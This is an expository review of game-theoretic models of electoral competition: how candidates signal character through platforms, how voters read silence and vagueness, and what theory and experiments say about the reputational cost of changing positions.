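| Candidates with character | Belief in character at the median | Furthest strategic platform from the median | Strategic candidates within 0.1 of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.40 | 82% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.35 | 54% |
| 90% | 71% | 0.22 | 67% |

When almost everyone has character, voters trust even a candidate at the median, so strategic candidates gain little by moving away, and the range of their platforms shrinks to the median as b approaches 1. Nearly all strategic candidates are also close to the median when almost nobody has character, but the range gets wider, approaching a distance of √λ, or about 0.41. A few still take positions far from the centre, and can win there, because voters can still believe that such a candidate is sincere.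 Kartik and McAfee call this effect of the mere possibility of character on platforms an "echo".

### Primaries

Kartik and McAfee also apply their idea to primaries, in a model with only three policies, −1, 0 and 1. Each party has two candidates, who commit to either the centre or their own party's extreme and keep that platform for the general election. The median voter in each primary wants the party's extreme, but also considers who is likely to win in the end.

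Without character, the model has an equilibrium in which every candidate chooses the centre. Primary voters accept this because an extremist would have no chance in the general election. Adding character eliminates this equilibrium if primary voters are risk-seeking.

To see why, suppose that all strategic candidates chose the centre. Any extremist would then certainly have character. If the right-wing party nominated an extremist and the left-wing party nominated a centrist, the centrist would win, and the right-wing voter would be no worse off than if her own party had also nominated a centrist. If both parties nominated extremists, each would have an even chance of winning, and the winner would certainly have character. She prefers that gamble to a centrist, so she has nothing to lose by nominating the extremist. This argument depends partly on her taste for risk. Kartik and McAfee note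 that even without character, the centrist equilibrium requires risk-seeking primary voters to reject a choice that could help them and could never hurt them.

The general-election voter can be indifferent between centrists and extremists in equilibrium only when the model includes character. Suppose that half of candidates have character and half of those are centrists. If strategic candidates choose the centre 90 percent of the time, voters believe that a centrist has character with a probability of 36 percent and an extremist with a probability of 83 percent. The general-election voter is indifferent if character is worth about 2.1 times what she loses from an extreme policy. An extremist then wins the nomination 85 percent of the time and, if nominated, wins the general election 29 percent of the time. A centrist wins the nomination 35 percent of the time and, if nominated, the general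 election 71 percent of the time. Both have about a one in four chance of taking office, so a strategic candidate has no reason to prefer either platform.

These figures require an extremist to beat a centrist in about 8 percent of their contests, although the voter is indifferent between them. Kartik and McAfee interpret such odds as uncertainty about the median that is resolved between the primary and the general election. Other equilibria can exist under the same conditions, because expectations are partly self-fulfilling. Primary voters prefer the kind of candidate they expect to win later, and their choice affects what general-election voters believe. The model therefore shows that character can help extremists win a primary, but doesn't predict that it will.

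### Candidates with different reputations

In *Supplementary Appendix for “Signaling Character in Electoral Competition”*, Kartik and McAfee (2006) let one candidate start with a better reputation, instead of assuming that both look equally trustworthy before they announce anything. With even a small advantage, the more trusted candidate wins for certain whenever he or she is strategic. For example, if λ is 0.166 and the candidates have character with probabilities of 60 and 50 percent, the more trusted candidate can offer the median voter a total of 0.056 and the other only 0.041.

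This result resembles those in models of observable valence, by Stephen Ansolabehere and James Snyder, Enriqueta Aragones and Thomas Palfrey, and Tim Groseclose. In these models voters already know that one candidate has an advantage unrelated to policy, and this advantage leads the candidates to choose different platforms. If the median voter's position is known, the stronger candidate can win for certain, but uncertainty about that position gives the weaker one a chance. In Kartik and McAfee's model, the same uncertainty gives a chance to a candidate with a weaker reputation for character. When neither candidate has a visible advantage, observable valence gives them no reason to choose different platforms. Strategic candidates in Kartik and McAfee's model still do so, because voters treat a platform as evidence of character.

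### Campaigns without commitment

The model also assumes that winners carry out the policy they announced. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* defends this assumption by citing a 2009 review by François Pétry and Benoît Collette, which concluded that politicians kept around 67 percent of their campaign promises. That rate is high enough for promises to matter, but the remaining third could include many lies.

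Kartik and McAfee therefore consider a version in which campaign promises are not binding. Each politician has a policy they will carry out if elected, and f now describes how common each of these policies is. Candidates with character announce their true intentions, while strategic candidates say whatever will get them elected. Voters care only about policy, but they still value character because a candidate who has it will carry out the policy they announced.

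Suppose again that half of candidates have character, intentions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the median is 0.5 and losses are squared distances. A strategic candidate's announcement reveals nothing about their intentions, so the median voter expects an average loss of 1/12 from any strategic candidate. In equilibrium, strategic candidates announce policies within 0.25 of the median. Voters believe that a candidate who announces the median has a 25 percent chance of having character, and this rises to 100 percent at the edge of the band. The pattern is the same as before, even though this version does not assume that voters value character for its own sake.

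However, character can now count against a candidate. If someone announces 0.9, the median voter expects a loss of 0.16 if the candidate is honest and about 0.083 if the candidate is lying, so she would rather the candidate were lying. Similarly, if winners keep their stated promises but can also act in ways voters can't see, a voter on the far right might hope that a centrist's public moderation is insincere. Kartik and McAfee show that the equilibrium still holds with such differences between voters if the value of character doesn't vary too sharply with their ideal points.

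Kartik and Van Weelden's *Cheap Talk in Elections* places the version without commitment among models in which campaign statements carry no penalty, while other models penalize lying. Asako's *Campaign promises as an imperfect signal* (2015) takes the second approach. Winners face a larger penalty the further they depart from their platforms, and voters don't know which policies the candidates prefer. When voters think that a candidate is probably extreme, an extreme candidate sometimes imitates a moderate one and otherwise moves closer to the median. Moderate platforms thus attract suspicion in this model too, but voters suspect a hidden extremist, whose aims they can partly guess. In Kartik and McAfee's model, a strategic candidate has policy aims only in the version without commitment.

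### Similar theories of hidden motives

Steven Callander had developed a similar theory by 2005 and published it in 2008 as *Political Motivations*. *Political Motivations* assumes that some candidates want office and others care about policy. Voters can't see the difference directly, but it matters to them because policy-motivated winners put more effort into carrying out their platforms. Office-motivated candidates have an advantage in the campaign, but competition limits it, and policy-motivated candidates still win a significant share of elections.

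Callander and Simon Wilkie made honesty the hidden trait in another model from 2005. Winners follow their own preferences, whatever they promised. Some candidates lose nothing by lying about those preferences, while others lose more the bigger the lie. Candidates who can lie freely are again favoured, but they don't always win.

Both models share several results with Kartik and McAfee's. The median voter doesn't always choose the nearer candidate and is indifferent between most platforms. The less desirable candidates are unpredictable and tend towards the centre, and voters trust candidates more the further they stand from the centre. This agreement is reassuring because the three models involve different hidden traits, but they aren't fully independent evidence, since in all three the undesirable candidates have the strongest motive to be popular.

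The better candidates in Callander's model are motivated by policy, and will compromise on a platform if this leads to a better policy in the end. Those in Kartik and McAfee's model have character and won't compromise, because they object to announcing something insincere, regardless of what happens afterwards. Kartik and McAfee think this is closer to what people ordinarily mean by character.

When all candidates can choose their platforms, there may be platforms that nobody is expected to use, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what voters should conclude from them. Callander, both alone and with Wilkie, needs extra assumptions about these beliefs to narrow down the equilibria. Kartik and McAfee avoid this problem because candidates with character appear at every platform in their model. The problem remains for silence, however, because none of their candidates can choose it.

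Kartik and McAfee show that if the hidden trait is competence and voters value it highly enough, incompetent candidates could spread out over platforms as strategic ones do, even though competent candidates are just as eager to win. But there is also an equilibrium in which every candidate chooses the median platform, because voters would take any other platform as a sign of incompetence. The claim that candidates must move apart therefore depends on some candidates being unwilling to change their platform to win, or on voters believing that some are.

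### The examples from real campaigns

One of Kartik and McAfee's examples is the Flemish Liberal Party (VLD) in Belgium. They write that in 1994 it promised to adopt whatever policy most Belgians preferred in a public poll, and lost by a large margin to a less centrist party. In 1999 it took a less centrist position without such a poll and won. On their reading, voters took the promise to follow the poll as a sign that the party's leaders lacked character.

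The electoral record doesn't fit this story very well. According to Swyngedouw and Beerten (1996), gains and losses in Flanders between the national elections of November 1991 and May 1995 were no more than two percentage points, apart from the disappearance of one small party. If voters punished the VLD for pandering in 1995, the punishment was small or something else made up for it. The party's victory in 1999 was also modest. Walgrave and De Swert (2002), in *Does news content matter*, report that the VLD became the largest party with only 22.6 percent of the Flemish vote, and that a majority in the regional parliament required at least four parties. A model of two candidates competing for the median voter describes such an election poorly. Kartik and McAfee themselves call character just one component of the change.

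John McCain fits the theory more closely. In a Republican primary debate in Iowa in 1999, he said he would tell the audience things they didn't want to hear, then attacked ethanol subsidies, which are popular in the state. All the other Republican candidates supported the subsidies or were neutral. McCain's introduction drew attention to how unpopular his position was, which is what a candidate would do to signal character. But he might also have been speaking to voters in other states, who pay for the subsidies and get less from them. And even if he was signalling character, he didn't necessarily have it, since in the model a strategic candidate sometimes does the same thing.

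George W. Bush won in 2004 with a platform well to the right of the centre. Many people attributed his victory to his apparent conviction, in contrast to his opponent, John Kerry. The model can explain why voters would reward conviction, but Kartik and McAfee say that Bush could have been a strategic politician imitating someone who had it.

These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. Kartik and McAfee chose them because they fit, and each has other plausible explanations. A test would have to measure how far candidates stand from the median and how sincere they seem to voters, then check whether candidates further from the median seem more sincere than otherwise similar ones. Kartik and McAfee call the problems of measuring these positions and beliefs "daunting".

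### Ties and the origin of character

The model's most obviously unrealistic prediction is that any two strategic candidates tie. Kartik and McAfee reply that this happens only because the candidates know exactly where the median voter is. Suppose that λ is 0.637 and that two strategic candidates stand at 0.3 and 0.6. A median voter at exactly 0.5 is indifferent. One at 0.51 votes for the candidate at 0.6, and one at 0.49 votes for the candidate at 0.3, even though the candidate at 0.6 is nearer to her. If the median voter is equally likely to be on either side of 0.5, each candidate has an even chance before the election, but one of them wins it clearly.

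This answers the objection about ties well, but only if the candidates have the same information about the median. Kartik and McAfee concede that private polls would complicate the analysis. The reply also still assumes that voters' suspicion of moderates exactly offsets the appeal of their policies. Voters could get this wrong, and if they trusted moderates a little too much, the median would again be the best position.

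Kartik and McAfee treat character as a fixed trait, arguing that people form it long before they enter politics. They admit that not explaining who becomes a candidate is a weakness, but point out that their results hold for any given share of candidates with character, so a fuller theory would still need these results.

The share of politicians with character may well change as they rise. In the case where λ is 0.166, half of the candidates have character but only 43 percent of the winners do. If each winner then ran for a higher office, character would become rarer at every step. It could instead become more common if voters learned which politicians were honest while they held lower offices and promoted them.

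Research on who enters politics is mixed. In Callander's model, citizens decide whether to run, and most candidates in every equilibrium care about policy. Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2019) tested a different model in the laboratory. Participants first competed to become their party's candidate, then made promises to voters, and the winners decided whether to keep them. The University of Bath's *Game theory experiment exposes trust issues in political campaigning* reports that the participants who invested most in being selected also broke their promises most. If real parties select candidates in a similar way, b could be lower among nominees than among the people who sought the nomination.

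Character may also be a matter of degree. In an earlier draft, Kartik and McAfee called their all-or-nothing assumption "stark" and suggested adding candidates who are willing to pander but dislike doing it. In Lleonart-Anguix's *A Model of Punitive Voting*, perceived integrity depends on conduct in office, and voters lower their opinion of a winner who departs from a promise. A voter may then choose an honest candidate over a dishonest one who promises exactly the policy she wants. In Kartik and McAfee's single election, by contrast, voters have only the platform to judge by.

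## Whether vagueness itself signals character or its absence

In Kartik and McAfee's model, every candidate announces a policy, but real candidates can decline to. *Are Voters Cursed When Politicians Conceal Policy Preferences?* (Szembrot, 2017) gives the example of Hillary Clinton. When a voter asked her in 2015 whether she supported the Keystone XL oil pipeline, she replied that she would answer if the question was still undecided when she became president. A voter might have concluded that she had an unpopular opinion to hide, that she would say nothing that could lose her votes, or that she sensibly wanted to wait.

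### Silence in the character model

Kartik and McAfee don't analyse silence, but their model can be extended to include it. Suppose strategic candidates may refuse to announce a policy, while candidates with character always announce the one they believe in. A silent candidate must then be strategic. Bayes' rule doesn't apply if nobody is silent in equilibrium, but voters can still draw this conclusion because candidates with character can't stay silent.

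The median voter can hope for at most μ(m) from a silent winner, the value of her favourite policy with no character. Every platform that strategic candidates use gives her α*, which is higher, because even a candidate at the median has some chance of having character. A silent candidate therefore loses to any strategic candidate who takes a position. When λ is about 0.637, for example, she gets at most 0 from a silent candidate and 0.25 from a strategic candidate's platform.

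Silence can survive only if some candidates with character are silent too. This is plausible, since an honest candidate may be undecided, or may think it wrong to make a promise before seeing the government's accounts. Suppose that the policies of silent winners are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which costs the median voter 1/12 on average. If α* stays at 1/4, she is willing to elect a silent candidate when

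λ × P(character | silence) − 1/12 ≥ 1/4.

She must therefore think a silent candidate at least 52 percent likely to have character. Before the campaign she put the chance at 50 percent, so silence has to raise her estimate slightly. If she were sure that a silent winner would choose the median policy, 39 percent would be enough. When λ is about 0.166, character makes up for less of the policy risk, and the threshold rises from 52 percent to about 75 percent.

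In a full equilibrium, α* also adjusts. If 20 percent of candidates with character are silent and λ is 0.637, about 18 or 19 percent of strategic candidates are silent too, and α* falls slightly, to 0.247. Strategic candidates thus imitate honest silence just as they imitate honest platforms. When λ is 0.166, only about 8 percent of them stay silent, because voters will accept silence only if few strategic candidates use it.

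Honest silence is worth less to voters if they value character only because it makes promises believable. In Kartik and McAfee's version without binding promises, the median voter cares only about the final policy. A silent candidate has made no promise, so it doesn't matter to her whether that candidate would have kept one. If silent winners' policies are again spread evenly, she expects a loss of 0.083 from any silent candidate, compared with 0.063 from a candidate on a platform that strategic candidates use. The silent candidate then loses to the one on that platform, even if every silent candidate is honest. A silent candidate would still beat a sincere one whose platform is more than about 0.29 from the median, because the sincere candidate would carry out that unpopular policy.

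### Silence as a sign of an unpopular view

Voters may also take silence as evidence about policy, just as customers suspect that a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene rating has a bad one. They reason that a restaurant with a good rating would have displayed it.

Szembrot applies this argument to gun control. The median voter wants mandatory registration and background checks. The Left party contains centrists who agree with her, moderates who would ban military-style assault rifles and extremists who would ban private ownership of handguns. The Right party also has centrists, along with moderates who would exempt some buyers from background checks and extremists who would let people own guns without registering them. Each party fields one candidate, who may announce his or her preferred policy or say nothing, but can't lie. The winner carries out the policy he or she prefers.

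A centrist has good reason to speak. Once the centrists have spoken, voters know that a silent candidate of the Left wants to ban either assault rifles or handguns. A moderate therefore gains by speaking too, to avoid being mistaken for an extremist. Only the extremists are left, and they gain nothing by speaking because voters can now infer their exact position from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling. If voters reason correctly, a candidate can't hide an unpopular view by saying nothing.

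The character model and the disclosure argument both make silence unattractive, but for different reasons. In the character model, voters learn that a silent candidate would say anything to win. In the disclosure argument, they learn that the candidate's policy is far from what they want, but nothing about the candidate's honesty. An extremist in Kartik and McAfee's character model gains credibility by announcing an unpopular policy, whereas one in Szembrot's disclosure model has no reason to announce it.

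### Voters who read too little into silence

Many candidates are silent on some issue without being extremists, so something must stop the unravelling. Szembrot suggests that voters don't fully understand why candidates stay silent, and borrows the idea of a cursed equilibrium, which the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005. A cursed voter's belief is a weighted average of the correct Bayesian belief, with weight 1 − χ, and her belief before the campaign, with weight χ. She draws the right conclusion from silence if χ is 0, but if χ is 1 she draws none and regards a silent candidate as a random member of the party.

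In an invented version of the gun-control example, 20 percent of each party's potential candidates are extremists, 40 percent are moderates and 40 percent are centrists. The median voter loses 1 for each step between the policy and the one she wants, so she loses an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.8, with a random candidate and 1 with an announced moderate.

Suppose at first that only extremists are silent. A silent candidate really costs her 2, but she puts the cost at

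2(1 − χ) + 0.8χ = 2 − 1.2χ.

If χ is above 0.83, this is less than 1, and the voter prefers the silent candidate to an announced moderate. Moderates then do better by staying silent too.

Once moderates stay silent too, silence is less of a bad sign. A silent candidate gives the voter an average loss of 1.33, which she underestimates as 1.33 − 0.53χ. She prefers a silent candidate to an announced moderate if χ is above 0.63. When χ is between 0.63 and 0.83, moderates can either keep speaking or stay silent, because silence looks worse to the voter when moderates usually speak.

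The thresholds depend on the mix of candidates and on voters' attitudes toward risk. The second mix in the table comes from survey figures that Szembrot cites. In 2012, 35 percent of Americans who reported an ideology called themselves middle of the road, and 8 percent called themselves extremely liberal or extremely conservative.

| Extremists, moderates and centrists | Median voter's loss | χ above which moderates may stay silent | χ above which they always do |
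|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | Distance | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | Squared distance | Never | Never |
| 8%, 57%, 35% | Distance | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 8%, 57%, 35% | Squared distance | 0.77 | 0.96 |

If a voter's loss grows with the square of her distance from a candidate's position and 20 percent of candidates are extremists, even a voter who learns nothing from silence prefers an announced moderate, because a random candidate gives her an expected loss of 1.2. The theory therefore works best when extremists are rare and voters are not very averse to risk. However, the survey describes voters, and candidates may well be more extreme.

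Experiments give some reason to expect high values of χ. Szembrot cites a 2007 study of auctions in which Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri estimated that almost half of the participants were fully cursed and about a fifth were Bayesian. But participants in a 2010 voting experiment were more sophisticated. An election depends on whether a majority of voters is above the threshold, so almost half would not be enough unless some partly cursed voters were also above it. Unlike bidders, voters also have opponents and journalists who are willing to explain what a candidate's silence means.

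When moderates are silent, extremists win more often. In the example with 20 percent extremists, they win 12 percent of elections if moderates are silent but only 4 percent if moderates speak, because then an extremist can win only when both parties field one. Silence also reduces moderates' share of wins from 32 percent to 24 percent, so the mistake hurts them as well as the median voter. Moderates stay silent only because voters would punish them for speaking. Szembrot suggests that debate moderators could help by giving less time to candidates who dodge questions.

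Szembrot applies the theory to issues with a few distinct options and doesn't expect it to explain vagueness about something like a tax rate. The theory also assumes that candidates can't bind themselves to a policy they dislike. If risk-averse candidates could do so, they would all promise what the median voter wants, however cursed she is. Voters must also notice the silence. A candidate who has said nothing about pensions may be hiding an opinion or may not have been asked.

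### Known and unknown politicians

A candidate whose views remain unclear can also harm voters after the election. In Kartik and Van Weelden's model, the winner learns something that voters don't know and then makes a decision. Only some politicians share the median voter's aims, but all want a reputation for sharing them, perhaps because it would help them win again.

An invented example shows why a voter might prefer a politician who openly disagrees with her. The election winner learns the size of the budget deficit, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The voter wants a cut in pensions if the deficit is above 50, and she loses the distance between the deficit and 50 if the decision is wrong. Some politicians agree with her, while others want a cut whenever the deficit is above 40. If she knows that the winner belongs to the second group, the winner has no reputation to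 protect and cuts pensions whenever the deficit is above 40. The decision is wrong for her when the deficit is between 40 and 50, so she loses 0.5 on average.

Suppose instead that she thinks the winner is equally likely to belong to either group. A pension cut would now make her suspect that the winner disagrees with her, so both kinds of politician are reluctant to make one. If this reluctance raises their thresholds by 20 points, those who agree with her cut pensions only above 70, and the others only above 60. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the winner agrees with her rises to 54 percent if there is no cut and falls to 43 percent if there is. She loses 2 on average if the winner agrees with her and 0.5 if not, or 1.25 overall, which is more than she would lose with the politician who openly disagreed.

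A little concern for reputation helps her. If it raised the thresholds by only 5 points, it would correct part of the second group's bias and halve her average loss from an unknown politician, from 0.25 to 0.125. She prefers the known opponent only if the increase is more than about 14 points and the disagreement is moderate. Her loss from a politician known to want cuts at any deficit above 10 would be 8, far more than from an unknown one in the example.

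This preference allows campaign statements to carry information even though candidates can say anything without direct penalty and are not bound by it. In the equilibrium that Kartik and Van Weelden study, politicians who share the voter's aims always say so, and the others sometimes admit that they don't. Suppose that half of the candidates in the pension example agree with the voter and that they care about reputation as much as before. If 78 percent of the others admit their disagreement, there is an 82 percent chance that a candidate who claims to agree with her really does. Because she is now fairly sure that this candidate agrees with her, a pension cut does less damage to the candidate's reputation, and the thresholds rise by only 11 points. Her average loss from this candidate is 0.5, the same as from one who has admitted disagreeing. She is therefore indifferent between them, and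 can favour candidates who admit disagreeing just enough to offset their loss of reputation.

Informative campaigns reduce the voter's average loss in this case from 1.25 to 0.5, but they can also increase it. If only 5 percent of candidates agreed with her, she would lose about 0.2 when campaigns revealed nothing, because concern for their reputations would restrain the many candidates who disagreed. She would still lose 0.5 with informative campaigns.

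Kartik and Van Weelden's equilibrium exists only if winners care enough about their reputation and voters don't already trust candidates too much. In the example, nobody would admit to disagreeing if more than 82 percent of candidates shared the voter's aims. The proof also assumes that candidates value holding office at least as much as a good reputation, so they will sacrifice some reputation for a better chance of winning. In *Directional cheap talk in electoral campaigns*, Schnakenberg finds that costless statements can also be informative when policy has several dimensions, because they can reveal the direction in which a candidate's views differ from the centre.

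Vagueness about aims has different effects from vagueness about policies. A politician whose aims are known is free to react to events, which makes individual decisions harder to predict but usually better for voters. Kartik and Van Weelden mention Richard Nixon, whose anti-communism was so well established that he could go to China without seeming soft on communism. They think the distinction may also reconcile two sets of findings. A 2016 study by Jon Rogowski and Patrick Tucker found that candidates lose support when voters are unsure of their ideology, but uncertainty about their policies does not seem to have a similar effect. On this account, Clinton's silence about a pipeline would have mattered little to voters who were already sure of her views on energy and the climate.

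### Evasiveness and flexibility

Voters may also judge a vague candidate's personality. Tomz and Van Houweling quote James Campbell's conjecture from 1983 that ambiguity could make a candidate look "evasive or spineless". They also consider the opposite possibility, that voters value a willingness to adapt to changing circumstances and would see a broad position as a good sign, especially if they aren't rigid about their own opinions. Szembrot adds that a candidate who finds it hard to choose a position may find it equally hard to make decisions in office.

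The character model can show when flexibility would outweigh suspicion. Suppose the median voter's ideal policy may change after the election, with a standard deviation of s, and a silent winner would follow the change while other winners would keep their promises. Each precise platform then lowers her expected payoff by s². If she is certain that silent candidates lack character, she expects 0 from silence and α* − s² from a strategic candidate's platform. Even then, some strategic candidates will choose silence once s² exceeds α*.

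When λ is 0.166, s must be above about 0.2, which is possible on an issue where circumstances change a lot. When λ is 0.637, s must be above 0.5, which is impossible if the voter's ideal policy always stays between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. Voters who care that much about character will not accept silence from a candidate they know is strategic. The calculation also favors silent candidates, because it assumes they would use their freedom for the voter's benefit.

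Campbell's study, *The electoral consequences of issue ambiguity* (1983), gives only limited support to his conjecture. It found no significant direct effect of ambiguity on the vote for American presidential candidates from 1968 to 1980, but winners were more likely than losers to be ambiguous on issues where their positions were far from the median. This suggests that candidates use vagueness to hide unpopular views, and that voters don't always see through it, as they would if unravelling were complete. But the study covers only four elections, and its measure of ambiguity, the spread of people's answers about a candidate's position, is unreliable.

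Vote totals can't show which interpretation is right. If some voters think a vague candidate is evasive and others think the same candidate is flexible, the two reactions could cancel out. A loss of votes is also hard to interpret. Simas found in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* that ambiguity about healthcare hurt Kamala Harris relative to Elizabeth Warren among some voters. Those voters may have thought Harris was evasive, or they may have feared the policy she might choose.

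A better test would randomly show people the same candidate with either a vague or a precise position, then ask what they think of the candidate as well as how they would vote. If vagueness looks evasive, people should rate the candidate as less honest. If it looks flexible, they should expect the candidate to respond better to new information. If they think the candidate is hiding an unpopular view, they should expect a policy further from the median than they would from a typical member of the party.

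The type of issue should matter too. A candidate can't know how severe the next recession will be, so voters who value flexibility should tolerate vagueness about how to respond to it. They should be less tolerant of vagueness on abortion, where most politicians have known their opinion for years and new facts are unlikely to change it. Voters who simply dislike evasiveness should distinguish less between the two issues, unless they consider whether an honest candidate could be undecided.

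An experiment could also vary the reason a candidate gives for being vague. A candidate who says "I will decide when the budget figures come out in March" names the missing information and a date by which voters can expect an answer. Clinton's reply about Keystone gave a date of sorts, but did not say what she expected to learn by then. If voters punish both kinds of answer equally, they probably dislike vagueness itself. If they punish only the second, candidates can avoid looking evasive by explaining what they are waiting for, although strategic candidates would soon learn to do the same.

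## The reputational cost of changing a stated position

A candidate who has promised nothing can take any position later without contradiction, while one who has taken a position may have to choose between keeping an unpopular policy and flip-flopping. John Kerry supported the invasion of Iraq before opposing it and lost the 2004 presidential election. Mitt Romney changed his position on abortion and other issues and lost in 2012. *Strategic flip-flopping in political competition*, by Gaëtan Fournier, Alberto Grillo and Yevgeny Tsodikovich, notes that people often link these defeats to the candidates' shifting views, but scholars disagree about how much accusations of flip-flopping hurt Kerry.

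If voters do punish flip-flops, candidates have a reason to say nothing until they know what voters want. How strong that reason is depends on how severely voters punish them, how much candidates still have to learn, and how voters react to silence.

### The best revised position

In the model by Fournier and colleagues, two candidates announce positions when they know only that the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They then learn where the median is and may move. A voter at t values a candidate who has moved from x to y at

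−(t − y)² − a(y − x)².

The first term is the usual loss from policy. The second is a penalty for changing position, where the parameter *a* measures how much voters dislike changes. Voters believe that the candidate will carry out the new policy, but they think less of the candidate for changing position.

If the median turns out to be m, the candidate wants to minimise (m − y)² + a(y − x)². A small step towards the median lowers the first term at a rate of 2(m − y) and raises the second at a rate of 2a(y − x). The two rates are equal at

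y = (m + ax) / (1 + a),

which is a weighted average of the median and the old position. The candidate has then moved a distance of (m − x)/(1 + a) and is still a(m − x)/(1 + a) away from the median. Putting both distances into the formula gives the median voter's remaining loss:

[a / (1 + a)] (m − x)².

Suppose a candidate announced 0.2, the median turns out to be 0.6, and a is 1. The best revised position is 0.4, which only halves the median voter's loss, from 0.16 to 0.08. Half of the remaining loss comes from policy and half from the penalty. Moving all the way to 0.6 would leave the loss at 0.16, all of it from the penalty.

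### When silence is better

Platforms in this model are single points, so candidates can't be vague. But suppose a rival says nothing at first and announces 0.6 once the median is known. The rival hasn't changed position, but voters impose a penalty, c, for the earlier vagueness. The median voter's loss from the rival is then just c, so the rival wins if c is below 0.08, ties at 0.08, and loses to the candidate who flip-flopped if c is higher.

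In practice, candidates must choose between speaking and waiting before they know the median. Suppose one commits to 0.5 and can revise that position later, while the other waits. With a median equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the one who waits wins more than half of the time if

c < a / [16(1 + a)].

Both candidates wait below this limit and commit to 0.5 above it. When a is 1, the limit is about 0.03. It is lower than 0.08 because the median is usually closer to 0.5 than it was to the unlucky candidate's first position, which was 0.4 away.

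The formula also shows when a penalty for flip-flops gives no reason to be vague. If a is zero, changing position carries no penalty, so a candidate loses nothing by speaking early. Candidates who expect no more information before the election gain nothing by waiting. If candidates already know that the median is between 0.4 and 0.6, the limit on c falls to a twenty-fifth of its previous value, because an early position can't be far wrong. If c is above 1/16, candidates commit early however harshly voters punish flip-flops, because a candidate stuck at 0.5 is still close enough to the median to win more than half of the time.

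### Early positions when candidates must speak

Fournier, Grillo and Tsodikovich add a second cost of changing position. To tell voters about the change, a candidate must pay a fixed share, φ, of the value of winning. If both costs are high enough, the candidates take different positions from the start.

As in the basic model, each candidate wants to be closer to the median than the rival. Each also wants a lead too large for the rival to overturn by moving, because then neither has to move and the leader wins without incurring φ. Such leads are more common when the candidates stand further apart.

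| Penalty for changing, a | Early positions | φ must be above | Chance that neither has a safe lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 and 0.77 | 0.43 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.31 and 0.69 | 0.31 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.41 and 0.59 | 0.15 | 3% |

When neither lead is safe, the candidate closer to the median moves with probability 1 − φ and the other with probability φ. If φ is 0.2, those probabilities are 80 and 20 percent. The candidate further away wins only by moving when the other does not, which happens 4 percent of the time. Most flip-flops in this equilibrium are therefore small moves by the favourite to secure victory, and all are towards the centre. If φ is too low, there is no exact equilibrium, and the candidates take almost the same position in the middle.

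Two equally placed candidates are better off when voters are strict about flip-flops, because they have to change position less often. But each would like voters to be lenient towards him or her alone. If a is 0.25 for one candidate and 1 for the other, and φ is high enough, the first starts at 0.57 and the second at 0.81.

All these positions are precise. If voters didn't mind silence at all, a candidate who waited and then announced the exact median would beat either of them. The result explains why candidates differ when they have to speak early, but it doesn't show that they would choose to speak early.

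### How much voters punish flip-flops

Politicians usually change position when they expect to benefit, so past elections are weak evidence of how much a change would have hurt the politicians who didn't make one. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the changes at random.

For their 2012 manuscript *Candidate repositioning*, Tomz and Van Houweling asked people to choose between two candidates after reading each one's past and present positions on abortion and on taxes for wealthy Americans. Some pairs contained two consistent candidates, some two inconsistent ones, and some one of each. Inconsistent candidates received 43 percent of the vote on average and consistent ones 57 percent, according to *A Guide to Flip-Flopping*, the Stanford Review's report of a talk by Van Houweling. Voters punished changes on taxes more than changes on abortion.

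Moving to a popular position can still win votes. In the same research, 63 percent of people wanted higher taxes on the wealthy and only 7 percent wanted lower ones. If both candidates had originally supported a cut, one who switched to an increase gained 15 points, which is less than closeness to voters on policy alone would predict. Candidates who moved from one side to the middle, as they often do after a primary, tended to lose votes because their old supporters left and moderates disliked the change.

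In *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016) described a fictional state representative, Mark Jones, to participants in two experiments. In the first, Jones had always held the same view on abortion, had changed it the previous year, or had changed it 20 years earlier. In the second, the recent change concerned abortion, the retirement age, nuclear power or sending troops to fight Islamic State. Participants rated Jones's honesty, job performance and decision-making, and said how likely they would be to vote for him.

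The penalty varied by issue and was smaller for older changes. People still liked a politician who had switched to their view better than one who had never held it. This difference was clear for abortion and troops, borderline for nuclear power and not statistically significant for the retirement age. But a switch that pleases some people may anger others, and people with no opinion have no reason to reward it. Doherty and colleagues estimate that switching position on abortion lowers a politician's average rating by 0.229 units on their scale if the public is evenly divided. The loss is close to zero if 40 percent strongly support the new position, 40 percent oppose it only somewhat and the rest don't care. They conclude that a switch may reduce a politician's overall support unless a supermajority favours the new position.

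Two more experiments found similar penalties. *Way She Moves* surveyed 6,957 people in Flanders, who judged politicians negatively for changing position often, but on most measures judged women no more harshly than men. *Candidate repositioning valence and backfire* (Gooch, 2022) found that people viewed a politician less favourably after the politician changed position between the campaign and taking office.

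Accusing a politician of flip-flopping may not increase the damage. LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop* (2022) summarises the same experiment, in which a politician broke a promise to raise the limit on asylum seekers. The politician's average favourability was 42.8 among people who heard only about the change, but 46.4 among those who also heard that voters had criticised it as a flip-flop. The critics in the experiment were unelected groups, so an attack by a rival candidate might work differently.

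These penalties seem large compared with those for vagueness, since Tomz and Van Houweling found in 2009 that ambiguity did not repel voters on average. In the formula above, even a small penalty for flip-flops makes waiting the better choice if c is close to zero. But no one has estimated a and c for the same candidates and issue, and a campaign needs both to decide whether to wait.

### What the change reveals

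When a candidate changes position, voters may dislike the inconsistency itself, doubt that the candidate will carry out the new policy, or take the change as a sign of bad character. A candidate can avoid the first objection by waiting to take a position, but voters who want evidence of character may distrust that silence too.

The experiment on taxes provides some evidence that people doubt a candidate who has changed position. When a candidate had always supported higher taxes on the wealthy, 84 percent of people believed that he would try to raise them. When he had switched from supporting a cut, only 54 percent believed this, while 36 percent expected no change and 8 percent expected a cut.

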